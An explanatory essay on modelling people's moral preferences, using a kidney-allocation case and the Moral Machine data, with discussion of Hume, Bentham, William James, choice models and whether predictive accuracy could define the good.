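# Predicting moral preferences, and whether such a science could define the good

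## What moral preferences are and what it would mean to formalise the good

A moral preference is a person's ranking of options by how they think people ought to act or how things ought to turn out, rather than by what they want for themselves. The usual evidence for one is a moral judgment, a verdict that an act, a person or an outcome is right, wrong, good or bad. Psychologists and philosophers have long studied such judgments, and more recently computer scientists have built models that predict them. If these models could accurately predict how people choose on ethical questions, could humanity use them to write a precise definition of the good, meaning what is in fact worth choosing or bringing about, whatever anyone currently thinks of it?

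The proposal has four steps. First, researchers collect moral choices from many people and fit a model to them. Second, they correct the preferences behind the choices for ignorance and error. Third, they combine the corrected preferences of people who disagree into a single ranking. The last step is to claim that this ranking is the good.

Parts of this chain are already common practice. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers usually build software to reflect people's values. They show participants hypothetical choices, train a model to reproduce the preference ordering that seems to lie behind each participant's answers, and combine the orderings if the software is to serve several people. This method rests on the assumption that participants have stable preferences. It neither includes nor needs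 the last step, since a hospital could make good use of a model of its doctors' judgments without anyone believing that the model defines the good.

Each step needs its own justification, because success at one does not justify the next. A model that predicts choices perfectly also predicts the mistaken ones. Correcting mistakes requires a standard for what counts as a mistake. Combining people's preferences requires a reason to prefer one procedure to another, and people who disagree about ethics may well disagree about the procedure too. The final claim is philosophical, and more predictive accuracy would not support it.

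### One kidney, two patients

We can test the steps on a single case. A hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. Patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, has one elderly dependant and has waited 5 years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependants and has waited 3 years. Who should get the kidney?

The case comes from an experiment with 82 people recruited online, reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). The answers divided almost evenly, 52.9% for A and 47.1% for B. The two patients also differed in body weight and in how many hours they could work afterwards, so the split does not isolate the effect of the other three features. People disagree when the considerations conflict, but in another case from the experiment, the patient who would gain more years also had more dependants and had waited longer,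 and 99.2% of answers favoured that patient.

A patient who does not get the kidney goes back to waiting and may die before another comes. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network designs the allocation policies. Keswani and colleagues explain that such policies are generally meant both to get the most benefit from transplants and to reduce racial and socioeconomic disparities. Those aims can conflict, much as years gained and time on the list do here.

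### What people do, want and judge, and what is right

Suppose a doctor must decide which of two patients, A or B, receives a kidney, and A is the doctor's sister. The doctor may want A to have it, judge that B ought to have it, and give it to A anyway. The personal want, the moral judgment and the act are all facts about the doctor. The doctor's state of mind does not obviously settle whether B really ought to have had the kidney.

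Researchers have to decide which of these they are measuring. Boerstler and colleagues aimed to measure judgments, so they asked participants who should get the kidney, not whom they would give it to. Other data mix the categories. According to the essay *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, most people want to give to a charity that appeals to them emotionally, even when they know that others could do more good per dollar. Donation records would therefore be a poor guide to what donors believe does the most good. They also wouldn't show that donors act against their consciences, since donors regard giving by personal taste as morally acceptable. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, discusses the wider "attitude-behaviour gap" between what people say they prefer and what they do, and notes that circumstances or a trade-off with another value may keep people from acting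 on their values.

Some economists identify a person's preferences with their choices, an approach called revealed preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a kind of judgment that explains choices but is not identical with them. On either reading, a preference belongs to somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) therefore separates "this person prefers X to Y" from "X is better than Y", but observes that the two relations seem to share the same logical structure. This makes it easy to mistake a formula that describes what somebody prefers for one that describes what is better.

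### From "is" to "ought"

Descriptive ethics is the study of what people believe about right and wrong, while normative ethics is the study of what they ought to do. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg was doing descriptive ethics when he gave boys and young men moral dilemmas and asked for their reasons. He could have reported every answer accurately without learning whether any of them was right.

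David Hume gives the classic statement of the gap in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, at the end of the section *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*. He remarks that writers on morality begin with statements about what "is" and "is not", then pass without notice to "ought" and "ought not". He says that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that the writer owes a reason for deriving it from statements of a different kind. In the kidney case, the premise might be that most people judge that A should get the kidney, and the conclusion that A should get it. The conclusion follows if we add that whatever most people judge right is right, but that is itself a moral claim, and no survey of moral judgments contains it.

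Hume thought moral psychology was relevant. Just before that passage, he asks the reader to examine a wilful murder and look for the fact called vice. The reader will find passions, motives and thoughts, but no vice until they look within themselves and find a sentiment of disapproval. If vice comes from that sentiment, moral sentiments are the right thing to study. This still leaves open what to say when two people examine the same case and feel differently, as the respondents evidently did over A and B.

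Hume also distinguishes mistakes of fact from mistakes of right. Someone who wants a fruit because it looks delicious from a distance, when it is actually disagreeable, has made a mistake of fact, which better information would correct. A "mistake of right" presupposes a real right and wrong independent of the person's judgment. A researcher therefore needs no moral view to correct a respondent who misread how many years a patient would gain, but must already have a moral standard to correct a respondent for caring too much about waiting time.

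Philosophers still disagree about how much the gap rules out. *Morality and Cognitive Science*, a survey in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes some as holding that psychology has no bearing on how people ought to live. Others reply that if moral judgment aims at moral truth, psychologists can show when it is unreliable, as an engineer might with a faulty instrument. The reply has force, but while it gives psychologists a way to discard some judgments, it does not yet let them tell which of the rest are true. The British philosopher G. E. Moore denied that goodness can be defined in natural terms, and later defenders of a science of morality, such as Sam Harris, dispute this.

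### Orderings and utility functions

To put preferences into a definition one needs an exact way to write them down. Add a patient C, who would gain 5 years, has no dependants and has waited one year. Someone thinks it best to give the kidney to B, next best to give it to A, and worst to give it to C. That is a preference ordering over three options. Decision theorists usually require two things of such an ordering:

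- Completeness: of any two options, the person ranks one at least as high as the other. Ties count.
- Transitivity: if the person ranks B at least as high as A, and A at least as high as C, then they rank B at least as high as C.

When there are finitely many options, a utility function exists exactly when these conditions hold. A utility function assigns each option a number, with a preferred option getting a higher number. Here it could assign 3 to B, 2 to A and 1 to C, or equally 100, 2 and 1, since only the order matters. If the person instead preferred B to A, A to C and C to B, no numbers would work, because the number for B would have to be higher than itself.

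Often one wants to know how far apart the options are. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure this with lotteries. Imagine a draw that gives the kidney to B with probability *p* and to C otherwise, and look for the *p* at which the person finds the draw exactly as good as giving the kidney to A outright. Suppose it is 3/4. Setting the utility of C at 0 and of B at 1, the utility of A is

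*u*(A) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

The zero and the unit are arbitrary. If C is 1 and B is 5, then A is 4, which is still three quarters of the way from C to B. The method also assumes that people value a draw only for its possible results. That assumption fails for anyone who thinks drawing lots is itself a fair way to treat patients, as some people might well think in a case like this one.

These utilities alone cannot be compared between people. Two people might rank the options the same way and give the same answer about the draw, even though the options range from wonderful to terrible for one and from bad to slightly worse for the other. Anyone who adds up utilities across people therefore has to make a further assumption about how much weight to give each person's numbers.

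The other limit is that many people's preferences have gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences distinguishes gaps that reflection would fill in one way, gaps that it could fill in several ways, and gaps that nothing would fill. For example, a person may be unable to say whether the death of two particular acquaintances would be worse than the death of one particular friend. A survey that forces a choice will still get an answer, but if nothing would fill the gap, that answer is an artefact of the question.

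### What a formal definition would have to deliver

A formal definition of the good specifies its inputs and outputs exactly enough to fix an answer for every case it covers. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) shows how to represent any moral theory within a very large class by stating which properties of the options matter in a given context and how they matter. The paper defines a "rightness function", which takes as input each situation in which someone must act and outputs the set of permissible actions.

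In the kidney case, the situation is the two patients' records, and the output is A, B, or both if either choice would be permissible. A theory that counts only years of life gives B, and one that counts only time on the waiting list gives A. A theory that counts both must include either a rate for trading years of life against years of waiting or a rule that puts one first, because saying that both are important doesn't determine the output. If a definition is built from people's preferences, its input must also specify whose preferences, at what date, and under what conditions.

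A rule can be exact without defining the good. "Give the kidney to the patient whose surname comes first in the alphabet, and to the older one if the surnames match" is close to a perfect formal rule, but there is no reason to think its answers are right. The chain of steps is supposed to provide such a reason for its own answers.

A definition can also determine answers that nobody can work out. Every computer program, run on a given input, either stops eventually or runs for ever, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which in every case. Similarly, "what these patients' fellow citizens would agree on after a century of informed discussion" might have a definite answer if someone specified the conditions closely enough, even though nobody could hold the discussion. Predictive models could then help to estimate that answer, but their accuracy would not justify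 the definition.

### Bentham's sum and James's demands

People wanted an exact measure of the good long before there were models of moral preferences. Jeremy Bentham gave a procedure for calculating it in chapter IV of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). The value of a pleasure or pain to one person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. To judge an act, one also considers whether its pleasures and pains are likely to lead to more of the same or to their opposites, and how many people it affects. One then sums the pleasures and pains for each person affected and takes the balance across everyone.

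Bentham's procedure counts A's dependant in the kidney case directly, as one more person with pleasures and pains. Time already spent on the waiting list counts only if it affects somebody's future pleasure or pain, so the procedure leaves out the idea that A has earned a turn by waiting. Bentham did not expect anyone to carry out the whole calculation before every moral judgment. He thought that people could keep it in view, and that their actual reasoning would be more exact the closer it came to the full calculation.

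Bentham's quantities proved hard to measure, and in the early twentieth century the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that social scientists should use only the order in which people rank things. Preference then took over the role of pleasure. In philosophy, William James's essay *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life*, which he read at Yale in 1891, had already tied goodness to what beings ask for.

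James separates three questions: where moral ideas come from (the psychological question), what "good" and "obligation" mean (the metaphysical), and how to rank the goods that people recognise (the casuistic). He answers the metaphysical question by imagining a series of worlds. In a world of mere matter, with no one to care about it, no state is better than another. If the world contains one sentient being, whatever that being feels to be good is good, because there is no standard outside its feelings for them to match. With a second being, conflict becomes possible, and the philosopher wants to know whose ideals should yield. James denies that an abstract moral order could decide. He holds that some obligation exists wherever an actual being makes a claim, and only there. He challenges anyone who doubts this to take any demand, however slight, made by any creature, however weak, and prove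 that it should go unsatisfied. He thinks the only possible proof would be another creature's conflicting demand.

To settle the ranking, James considers several proposed essences of goodness, including happiness, the will of God and the survival of the species, but finds none that covers every case and gives usable answers. The most universal principle he can find is that "the essence of good is simply to satisfy demand". Since the world cannot satisfy all demands at once, the best act is the one that satisfies as many as possible and causes the least total dissatisfaction.

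If James is right, there is no gap between "is" and "ought" of the kind Hume described, because a demand already carries an obligation. But his steps are open to question. The article *Strenuous Moral Living*, in the journal *William James Studies*, suggests that he is analysing the conditions under which moral words make sense. Even if nothing could be good in a world where nobody cared, it would not follow that everything anyone cares about makes a claim on the rest of us, let alone that we should satisfy the greatest total of demands. It is also unclear how to measure that total, because James speaks both of the number of demands and of their amount. In the kidney case, A and A's dependant make two demands against B's one, but B stands to lose twice as many years.

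In his discussion of psychology, James gives a harder case, in which millions could be permanently happy on condition that one lost soul led a life of lonely torture. He expects us to feel at once how hideous it would be to accept. Simply counting demands seems to favour the bargain, unless the revulsion of everyone who hears of it also counts as a demand. By his own principle it does, since a demand "may be for anything under the sun". His raw material therefore includes more than moral preferences, covering both the patients' wish to live and a stranger's conviction that the queue should be fair.

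William James did not believe that ethics would become a finished science. He thought societies discover more inclusive arrangements by experiment, as when they gave up slavery and judicial torture, and that each arrangement leaves complaints that may overturn it. He wrote that there can be no final truth in ethics "until the last man has had his experience and said his say". The only complete and finally valid ranking he could conceive of was that of a divine thinker whose demands included everyone else's, but he added that even a person certain of the thinker's existence would not know what that ranking was.

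## How moral choices are collected and how far people differ

Researchers who model moral preferences usually collect people's answers to moral questions in one of four ways. They ask people to choose between two outcomes, rate short scenarios, fill in questionnaires about their values, or decide what happens to real money. The results depend heavily on the method. For example, people from the same population can look strongly partial or almost perfectly impartial depending on which answers the researcher offers them.

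### Four ways to ask

The kidney experiment used forced choices, in which participants saw two patients and had to pick one. These answers are quick to give and easy to model, since each one ranks one set of features above another. But the researcher does not learn how strongly a participant holds the view, or whether they would have found either choice acceptable.

Asking people to rate each option separately can reveal things that forced choices can't. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) gave students ten variants of the trolley problem. In the original version, a runaway trolley is heading for a group of people, and someone can pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill only one. The students rated from 1 to 5 how morally appropriate it would be to sacrifice the one, and separately how appropriate it would be to refuse. The correlation between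 the two ratings was only −0.12, so a student's view of one option was a poor guide to their view of the other.

Questionnaires ask about principles or character instead of cases. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, for example, asks people how relevant harm, fairness, loyalty and other considerations are when they decide whether something is right. In the Moral Identity Scale, which Bostyn and colleagues also used, people read nine words such as "generous" and "honest" and rate how important it is to them to be that kind of person. These answers describe a general outlook but do not determine verdicts on particular cases. Two people could both give fairness the top score and still disagree about whether it favours the patient who has waited longest.

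Games played for real money show what people do. In many of them, a player can either keep money or give it to a stranger, so the choice mixes what the player thinks is right with what they want. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, avoided this with a trolley game in which the decision-maker's own dollar is safe and only other participants' dollars are at risk.

### The Moral Machine

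The largest collection of moral choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016. In each scenario, a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it is about to kill one of two groups. Visitors see a picture of each outcome and click on one to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported that more than 2.3 million people took part and that the site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

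The dilemmas varied nine factors:

- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- women or men
- fit or less fit
- higher or lower social status
- crossing legally or illegally
- pedestrians or passengers
- staying on course or swerving

Each group had one to five characters, from a set of 20 that included a baby, a male executive, a homeless person and a dog. Visitors saw 13 dilemmas per session, nearly all drawn from about 26 million possibilities. An ordinary survey can compare two or three factors at once, but with so many answers, Awad and colleagues could estimate the weight of all nine factors when they conflicted.

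Participants selected themselves by coming across the site and playing, and they could share a summary of their choices with friends. Awad and colleagues think their sample is close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are interested in driverless cars, and warn policymakers against treating the results as the final word on what societies want. The answers also contain some noise. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) fitted predictive models to part of the data and found one dilemma in which over 99% of 649 participants let the car kill four people to save a dog and three cats. The researchers suspected that this was noise because their models predicted the opposite, based on answers to similar dilemmas.

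Awad and colleagues summarised the choices using the average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the change in the probability that people spare a group when one factor changes, averaged over the combinations of the other factors.

Suppose people make 200 choices between a child and an elderly person. In 100 of them the child is crossing illegally and the elderly person legally, and people spare the child 60 times. In the other 100 the child is crossing legally and the elderly person illegally, and people spare the child 90 times. Altogether they spare the child 150 times and the elderly person 50 times, so the AMCE of being young is

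150/200 − 50/200 = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.

The same choices also give the AMCE of crossing legally. People spare the legal crosser in 40 of the first hundred choices and 90 of the second hundred, or 130 of 200, so the AMCE is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30.

An AMCE depends on the mix of dilemmas. If 150 of the choices had involved a child crossing illegally and only 50 a child crossing legally, people with the same tendencies would have spared the child 135 times, and the AMCE of being young would have been 0.35. An AMCE also cannot show how a preference is spread across people. An AMCE of 0.50 could mean that everyone spares the young three times in four, or that three quarters of people always spare them and the rest never do. Anyone who wants to combine people's preferences needs to know which of these is true.

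The strongest preferences in the Moral Machine were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The AMCE for age was 0.49, which means visitors spared a young group over an old one about three times in four. They also favoured women, fit people, people of higher status and people crossing legally, but less strongly. Nearly half a million visitors answered questions about their own age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed a preference, and both men and women preferred to spare women. Individuals may still disagree, but these six characteristics are of little help in predicting who will.

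The preference for sparing the young, one of the three strongest, conflicts with the rules for automated driving that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, which prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues argue that a government which gives children no special status will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. They do not argue that the commission should have followed public opinion.

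### What cultures share and where they differ

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine AMCEs separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then grouped countries with similar results. Three clusters emerged:

- a Western cluster, with North America and much of Europe
- an Eastern cluster, with countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia
- a Southern cluster, with Latin America, France and some territories once under French leadership

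The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Respondents in the Southern cluster also favoured women and fit people unusually strongly, and favoured humans over pets less strongly than respondents elsewhere. Respondents in all three clusters gave about the same weight to crossing legally and had the same slight preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers.

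These differences are mostly of degree. Before grouping the countries, Awad and colleagues rescaled each preference by how much it varied between countries, so two countries can fall into different clusters even if most respondents in both would spare a child over an elderly person.

Some differences correlated with other features of the countries. Respondents in more individualistic cultures more strongly preferred saving the greater number and saving the young. Those in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare people who crossed the road illegally, and those in countries with more economic inequality gave more weight to status. The preference for sparing women was stronger in countries where women had better health and survival prospects. Because participants chose to take part, some of these patterns may reflect who finds such a website in each country.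 The clusters broadly match a cultural map that other researchers had drawn from different data, which is some reassurance.

Anthropologists' records, a different kind of evidence, suggest more agreement. In a 2019 study, Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic writing on 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperation: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting other people's possessions. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 treated the cooperative behaviour as good. This agreement is striking, even though not every kind of cooperation appeared in the records of every society, and an ethnographer's account of what a community values is not a survey of its members.

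The two findings are compatible. People everywhere may think it good to help relatives and good to divide things fairly, and still disagree about an official who gives a job to a cousin. Curry and colleagues asked whether each kind of behaviour counts as good, while participants in the Moral Machine had to choose between conflicting considerations. A definition of the good would have to resolve such conflicts.

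### Choices people would disown

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that gender should make no difference. If a man was on one side and a woman on the other, they had to choose which one would die. Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this design makes people appear to have preferences they do not have.

Researchers randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to two versions of a survey. In one, participants had to choose which of two groups a self-driving car should save. When the choice was between women and men, 87.7% chose women, and the overall results closely matched the Moral Machine's. The other version added a third option, to treat the lives of both groups equally, and 97.9% chose it in the question about gender. This was also the most popular answer to every other question except the one about saving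 more lives or fewer. In a further study, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considered personal features such as age and status.

Both results about gender could be true. Someone who thinks gender should not count still has to choose, and may lean slightly towards saving the woman. If most people lean the same way, forced choices turn that slight preference into a near-consensus. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but they would not show that people want cars to favor one race.

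In a published reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accepted that the method affects the results but objected to the wording of the third option, which, unlike the first two, did not mention killing. Describing the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately would make it sound much worse. They also pointed out that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it when choosing. If millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared from the data.

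Further evidence came from a page that some visitors saw after their 13 dilemmas, with a slider for each factor. Setting a slider to the middle meant that the factor should not count. Among 585,531 users, the middle was the most common position for gender, fitness, pedestrians or passengers, and staying or swerving, the four factors on which preferences in the dilemmas had been weak. For age, number of lives, species and legality, most users did not choose the middle. Social status was an exception, because people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but wanted status to make no difference when they set the slider. One weakness is that each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, which may have encouraged people to stay close to those choices.

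Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, noticed another problem with the third option. "Treat them equally" rules out some reasons for choosing, but leaves open what the car should do. They gave 102 people a definite rule as the third option: stay on course, pick at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. When staying on course was available, 76% chose it, compared with 67% for picking at random and 61% for alternating.

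The support for impartiality depends on both the wording and the feature in question:

| Third option | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, pick at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

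The samples also differed, so wording may not explain the whole decline. Still, the preference for sparing women largely disappears under every wording, while a majority of Paulo and colleagues' participants wanted to save the child even when they could choose an impartial rule. A model trained only on forced choices would treat both preferences as real. The kidney experiment has the same limitation, since its participants could not choose to draw lots.

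### Hypothetical and real choices

Almost all of these answers are about imaginary cases. To see whether such answers predict what people do, Bostyn and colleagues invited the students who had rated the ten dilemmas to a laboratory one or two weeks later. Each student saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine gave no shocks. Of the 192 students who went through with this, 16% did not press the button. Another 83 students only imagined the situation, and 34% of them said they would not press it.

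The students' ratings of the ten dilemmas predicted what people would say about the imaginary mice, but Bostyn and colleagues found no reliable link with what they did in the laboratory. Students whose ratings had been more favourable to sacrificing one for the sake of many had fewer doubts after their decision and felt less uncomfortable about it.

This result warrants some caution. On average, the students were 55% sure that no shock would come, so many were suspicious when they decided, although the results held when the researchers accounted for this. The ratings also measured what students thought was morally appropriate, which can differ from what they expected to do. In a commentary, Plunkett and Greene (2019) agreed with the general conclusion that research on hypothetical judgments cannot replace research on real decisions, but had reservations about the details.

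Later experiments did find a link between hypothetical answers and real decisions. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants decided whether two people would receive a real and painful shock or whether a third person would receive it instead. Their answers to the usual hypothetical dilemmas "moderately" predicted their decisions. Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". In Dickinson's money game, 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley problems four or five years earlier decided whether to divert a trolley that would destroy other participants' one-dollar bonuses. Those who had consistently minimised deaths in the earlier problems were more likely to minimise lost bonuses. The stakes were small, but any link after so many years is notable.

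Dickinson's categories also show how a moral view can enter the data before anyone fits a model. He classed doing nothing as an "immoral omission" whenever pulling the lever would have destroyed fewer bonuses. That includes people who refused to destroy one person's bonus to save five. Many philosophers would defend that refusal because they think actively harming someone is worse than letting harm happen.

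People do not always do what they judge right, so a gap between their answers and their conduct is not necessarily a failure for a science of moral preferences. In an earlier experiment by Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues, which Bostyn and colleagues discuss, people were more willing to hurt others for money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. It would be odd to conclude that their real choices better showed what they thought was right.

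The more serious problem is that the usual dilemmas omit things people care about. In the experiment with human shocks, participants faced the same decision twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Others did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim. A researcher who varied only the number of victims could not record either reason.

### Disagreement about facts and about values

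Some people in the shock experiment left the pair to suffer because they believed that pain is easier to bear in company. One explained that the two "have each other". Psychologists could test this factual claim, and if it turned out to be false, these participants might well change their minds. Others made the same choice because they would not actively harm anyone, and evidence about how much the shocks hurt would give them no reason to reconsider. A researcher who recorded only the choices could not tell the two groups apart.

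Differences between countries could also reflect either factual beliefs or moral views. Awad and colleagues suggest that respondents in countries with weaker institutions are more tolerant of illegal crossing because they are used to seeing people break rules with little punishment. These respondents may think that crossing on a red light shows little about how reckless someone is, which is a belief about their surroundings. Or they may think that people who break a traffic law should keep their claim to protection, which is a moral view. Similarly, a visitor who saves a doctor may value doctors' lives more, or may expect the doctor to save other people.

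One way to separate the two kinds of disagreement is to give everyone the same facts and see how much they still disagree. The kidney experiment came close to this. Every participant read the same records, but the answers still split almost evenly between patients A and B. Boerstler and colleagues designed some cases to be uncontroversial and others to divide people, so the split does not show how often people disagree about real patients.

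Even here, some of the disagreement could be about facts. The records did not show whether a heavier patient would face more risk in surgery, or whether the patient who had waited longer was now sicker, and participants may have made different assumptions. A researcher could test this by adding the missing facts to the records, or by asking participants what they had assumed and comparing only those who had assumed the same things. If they still disagreed about who should get the kidney, it would most likely be because they gave different weight to years of life, dependants and time spent waiting.

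## Mathematical models of moral choice

A choice model assigns a number to the weight people give each consideration, such as a patient's years of life or time spent waiting. Researchers estimate these numbers from people's past choices and use them to predict choices in new cases.

### From weights to probabilities

The standard model first gives each option a value. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Imagine someone whose weights are 0.01 for each year of life gained, 0.6 for each dependant and 0.1 for each year on the waiting list. For patients A and B in the kidney case, these weights give

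*v*(A) = 10 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.2

*v*(B) = 20 × 0.01 + 0 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The model then turns the two values into a probability:

P(A) = exp(1.2) / (exp(1.2) + exp(0.5)) = 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.65) ≈ 0.67,

where exp(*x*) means the number 2.718… raised to the power *x*. This person would choose A about two times in three. The formula goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959 and the economist Daniel McFadden in 1973.

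Only the difference between the values matters, so values of 10.7 and 10 would give the same probability. Equal values give a probability of one half. The near-even split in the actual experiment corresponds to a difference of about 0.12. To fit the model, a computer searches for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

If we double every weight, the difference rises to 1.4 and the probability of choosing A to 0.80, but one dependant still counts for as much as six years of waiting. The ratios between the weights therefore describe the trade-offs people would make, and the overall size of the weights describes how reliably they choose the option with the higher value. When researchers pool many people's answers, low reliability may also mean that people disagree, even if each is perfectly consistent.

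A fitted model is already a utility function for any patients whose records list the same features. However, it defines only what the respondents tend to choose.

### Adding rules

A model based only on who lives and who dies leaves out how the deaths come about. Many people are reluctant to divert a runaway trolley towards a bystander, even to save a larger number. Philosophers call a principle against doing so deontological, because it concerns the act itself and not only its results.

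Researchers represent such a principle as a fixed bonus or penalty that applies whenever the principle is relevant. Suppose a self-driving car can save one of two groups, whose members have total values of 1.2 and 0.5. The car must swerve to save the first group, and the model includes a penalty of 0.9 for swerving. This penalty lowers the first value to 0.3 and the probability of saving that group from 0.67 to 0.45. The penalty is the same whether swerving would save one person or five. A model that combines values for people with bonuses or penalties for principles is a hybrid.

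This is a natural way to describe someone who dislikes swerving but would do it to save enough people, but it poorly describes someone who thinks swerving into a bystander is always wrong, because enough lives on one side will outweigh any finite penalty. Fitting the model to that person's answers would produce a very large penalty. The model might then predict all their survey answers and still be wrong about a case with a million lives at stake.

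*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) suggests that people combine rules with outcomes because rules save effort. Nobody can keep track of everyone an act affects and also follow its consequences far into the future, so people group others together, look only a few steps ahead, or rely on a rule. If that is right, a penalty for swerving may be a shortcut rather than something people value for its own sake, and a definition of the good might not need it. But the argument is partly circular, because Kanwal and colleagues define the true moral value of a course of action as the total welfare that follows from it, with later welfare counting for less. A rule that forbids an act whatever its results could hardly be more than an approximation to that standard.

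### Fifteen million decisions

Agrawal and colleagues fitted three models to 15.2 million decisions from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose whom a self-driving car should kill. They used only the dilemmas in which both groups were pedestrians. The outcome model gave one weight to each of the 20 types of character. The rule model had two penalties, one for a group that the car could save only by swerving and one for a group that was crossing illegally. The hybrid model combined all 22 terms.

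They also trained a neural network, a flexible model that can learn almost any pattern but is hard to interpret. It received the same information about each dilemma and had more than 3,000 adjustable numbers. It did worse than the three simple models when trained on few decisions but outperformed all of them when trained on enough, which meant that people's choices contained patterns the simple models had missed.

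| Model | Share of choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.630 |
| Outcomes only | 0.719 |
| Hybrid | 0.756 |
| Hybrid after four rounds of refinement | 0.768 |
| Neural network | 0.768 |
| Table lookup | 0.804 |

The usual way to find a missing pattern is to look at a model's worst errors. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this works badly in a very large dataset. Let *f* be the true tendency in each dilemma, *g* the simple model's prediction, and *y* the recorded data, which equal *f* plus random noise. Then

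average of (*y* − *g*)² = average of (*f* − *g*)² + variance of the noise.

The more different dilemmas there are, the more likely the largest errors are to come from freak results. The dilemma with the dog and three cats is one example. In 44 other dilemmas of the same type, only 11% to 26% of participants chose to kill the humans, so changing the model to fit this one would have made the model worse.

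Their solution, which they call scientific regret minimization, is to compare the simple model with the neural network's predictions instead of the data. The network has learned from millions of similar dilemmas, so a single freak result has little effect on it. Where the two models disagree most, a researcher looks for a principle that would explain the difference, adds it to the simple model, refits it and repeats the process. This helps only if the network's errors are smaller than the noise in the data. Nobody can check that directly, so when the network began to outperform the simple models, the researchers took this as a good enough sign.

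The first comparison identified dilemmas in which the car would kill a person crossing illegally unless it swerved into an animal crossing legally. In one of these, the hybrid predicted that 70% of participants would let the person die, while the network predicted 27% and the true figure was 30%. The two penalties added up to more than the difference in value between a human and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a rule in favour of saving humans over animals, along with similar rules for age, sex, fitness, status and number. Later rounds added finer distinctions and combinations, such as humans crossing illegally when the alternative was to kill animals. After four rounds the hybrid matched the network's accuracy, and a reader could still inspect every term.

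The last row of the table estimates the predictive ceiling, the best accuracy a model could reach on these answers if it were given only the dilemma. The estimate comes from predicting that everyone made the most common choice in each dilemma. If 75% of people swerve in some dilemma, no such model can be expected to predict more than 75% of their answers correctly. But these predictions were tested on the same answers used to make them, while the other models were tested on new dilemmas. When a dilemma has only one recorded answer, the prediction is always right. The true ceiling is therefore probably below 0.804, and the best models are closer to it than they appear. A model that also used information about who was answering might exceed it.

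### Criminals, dogs and children

The rule in favour of humans improved the model overall but made it worse at dilemmas in which the human was a criminal, so Agrawal and colleagues added a separate term for criminals against animals. They then registered their predictions and tested the pattern in a new experiment. Participants chose between a dog and one of four people: a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or another adult man. Participants saved the criminal at a rate 11% to 28% lower than the others. The difference was statistically significant in all 18 comparisons, but it does not mean that most participants preferred the dog.

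The researchers interpret the result as dehumanisation, meaning that participants withheld from criminals a protection they gave to others simply for being human. They also consider two other motives, a wish to punish and a concern about what the criminal might do next, but think the weight for criminals already covers both. That is hard to establish from the model, because the extra term shows only that a single weight for criminals does not fit the data, and several motives could explain this.

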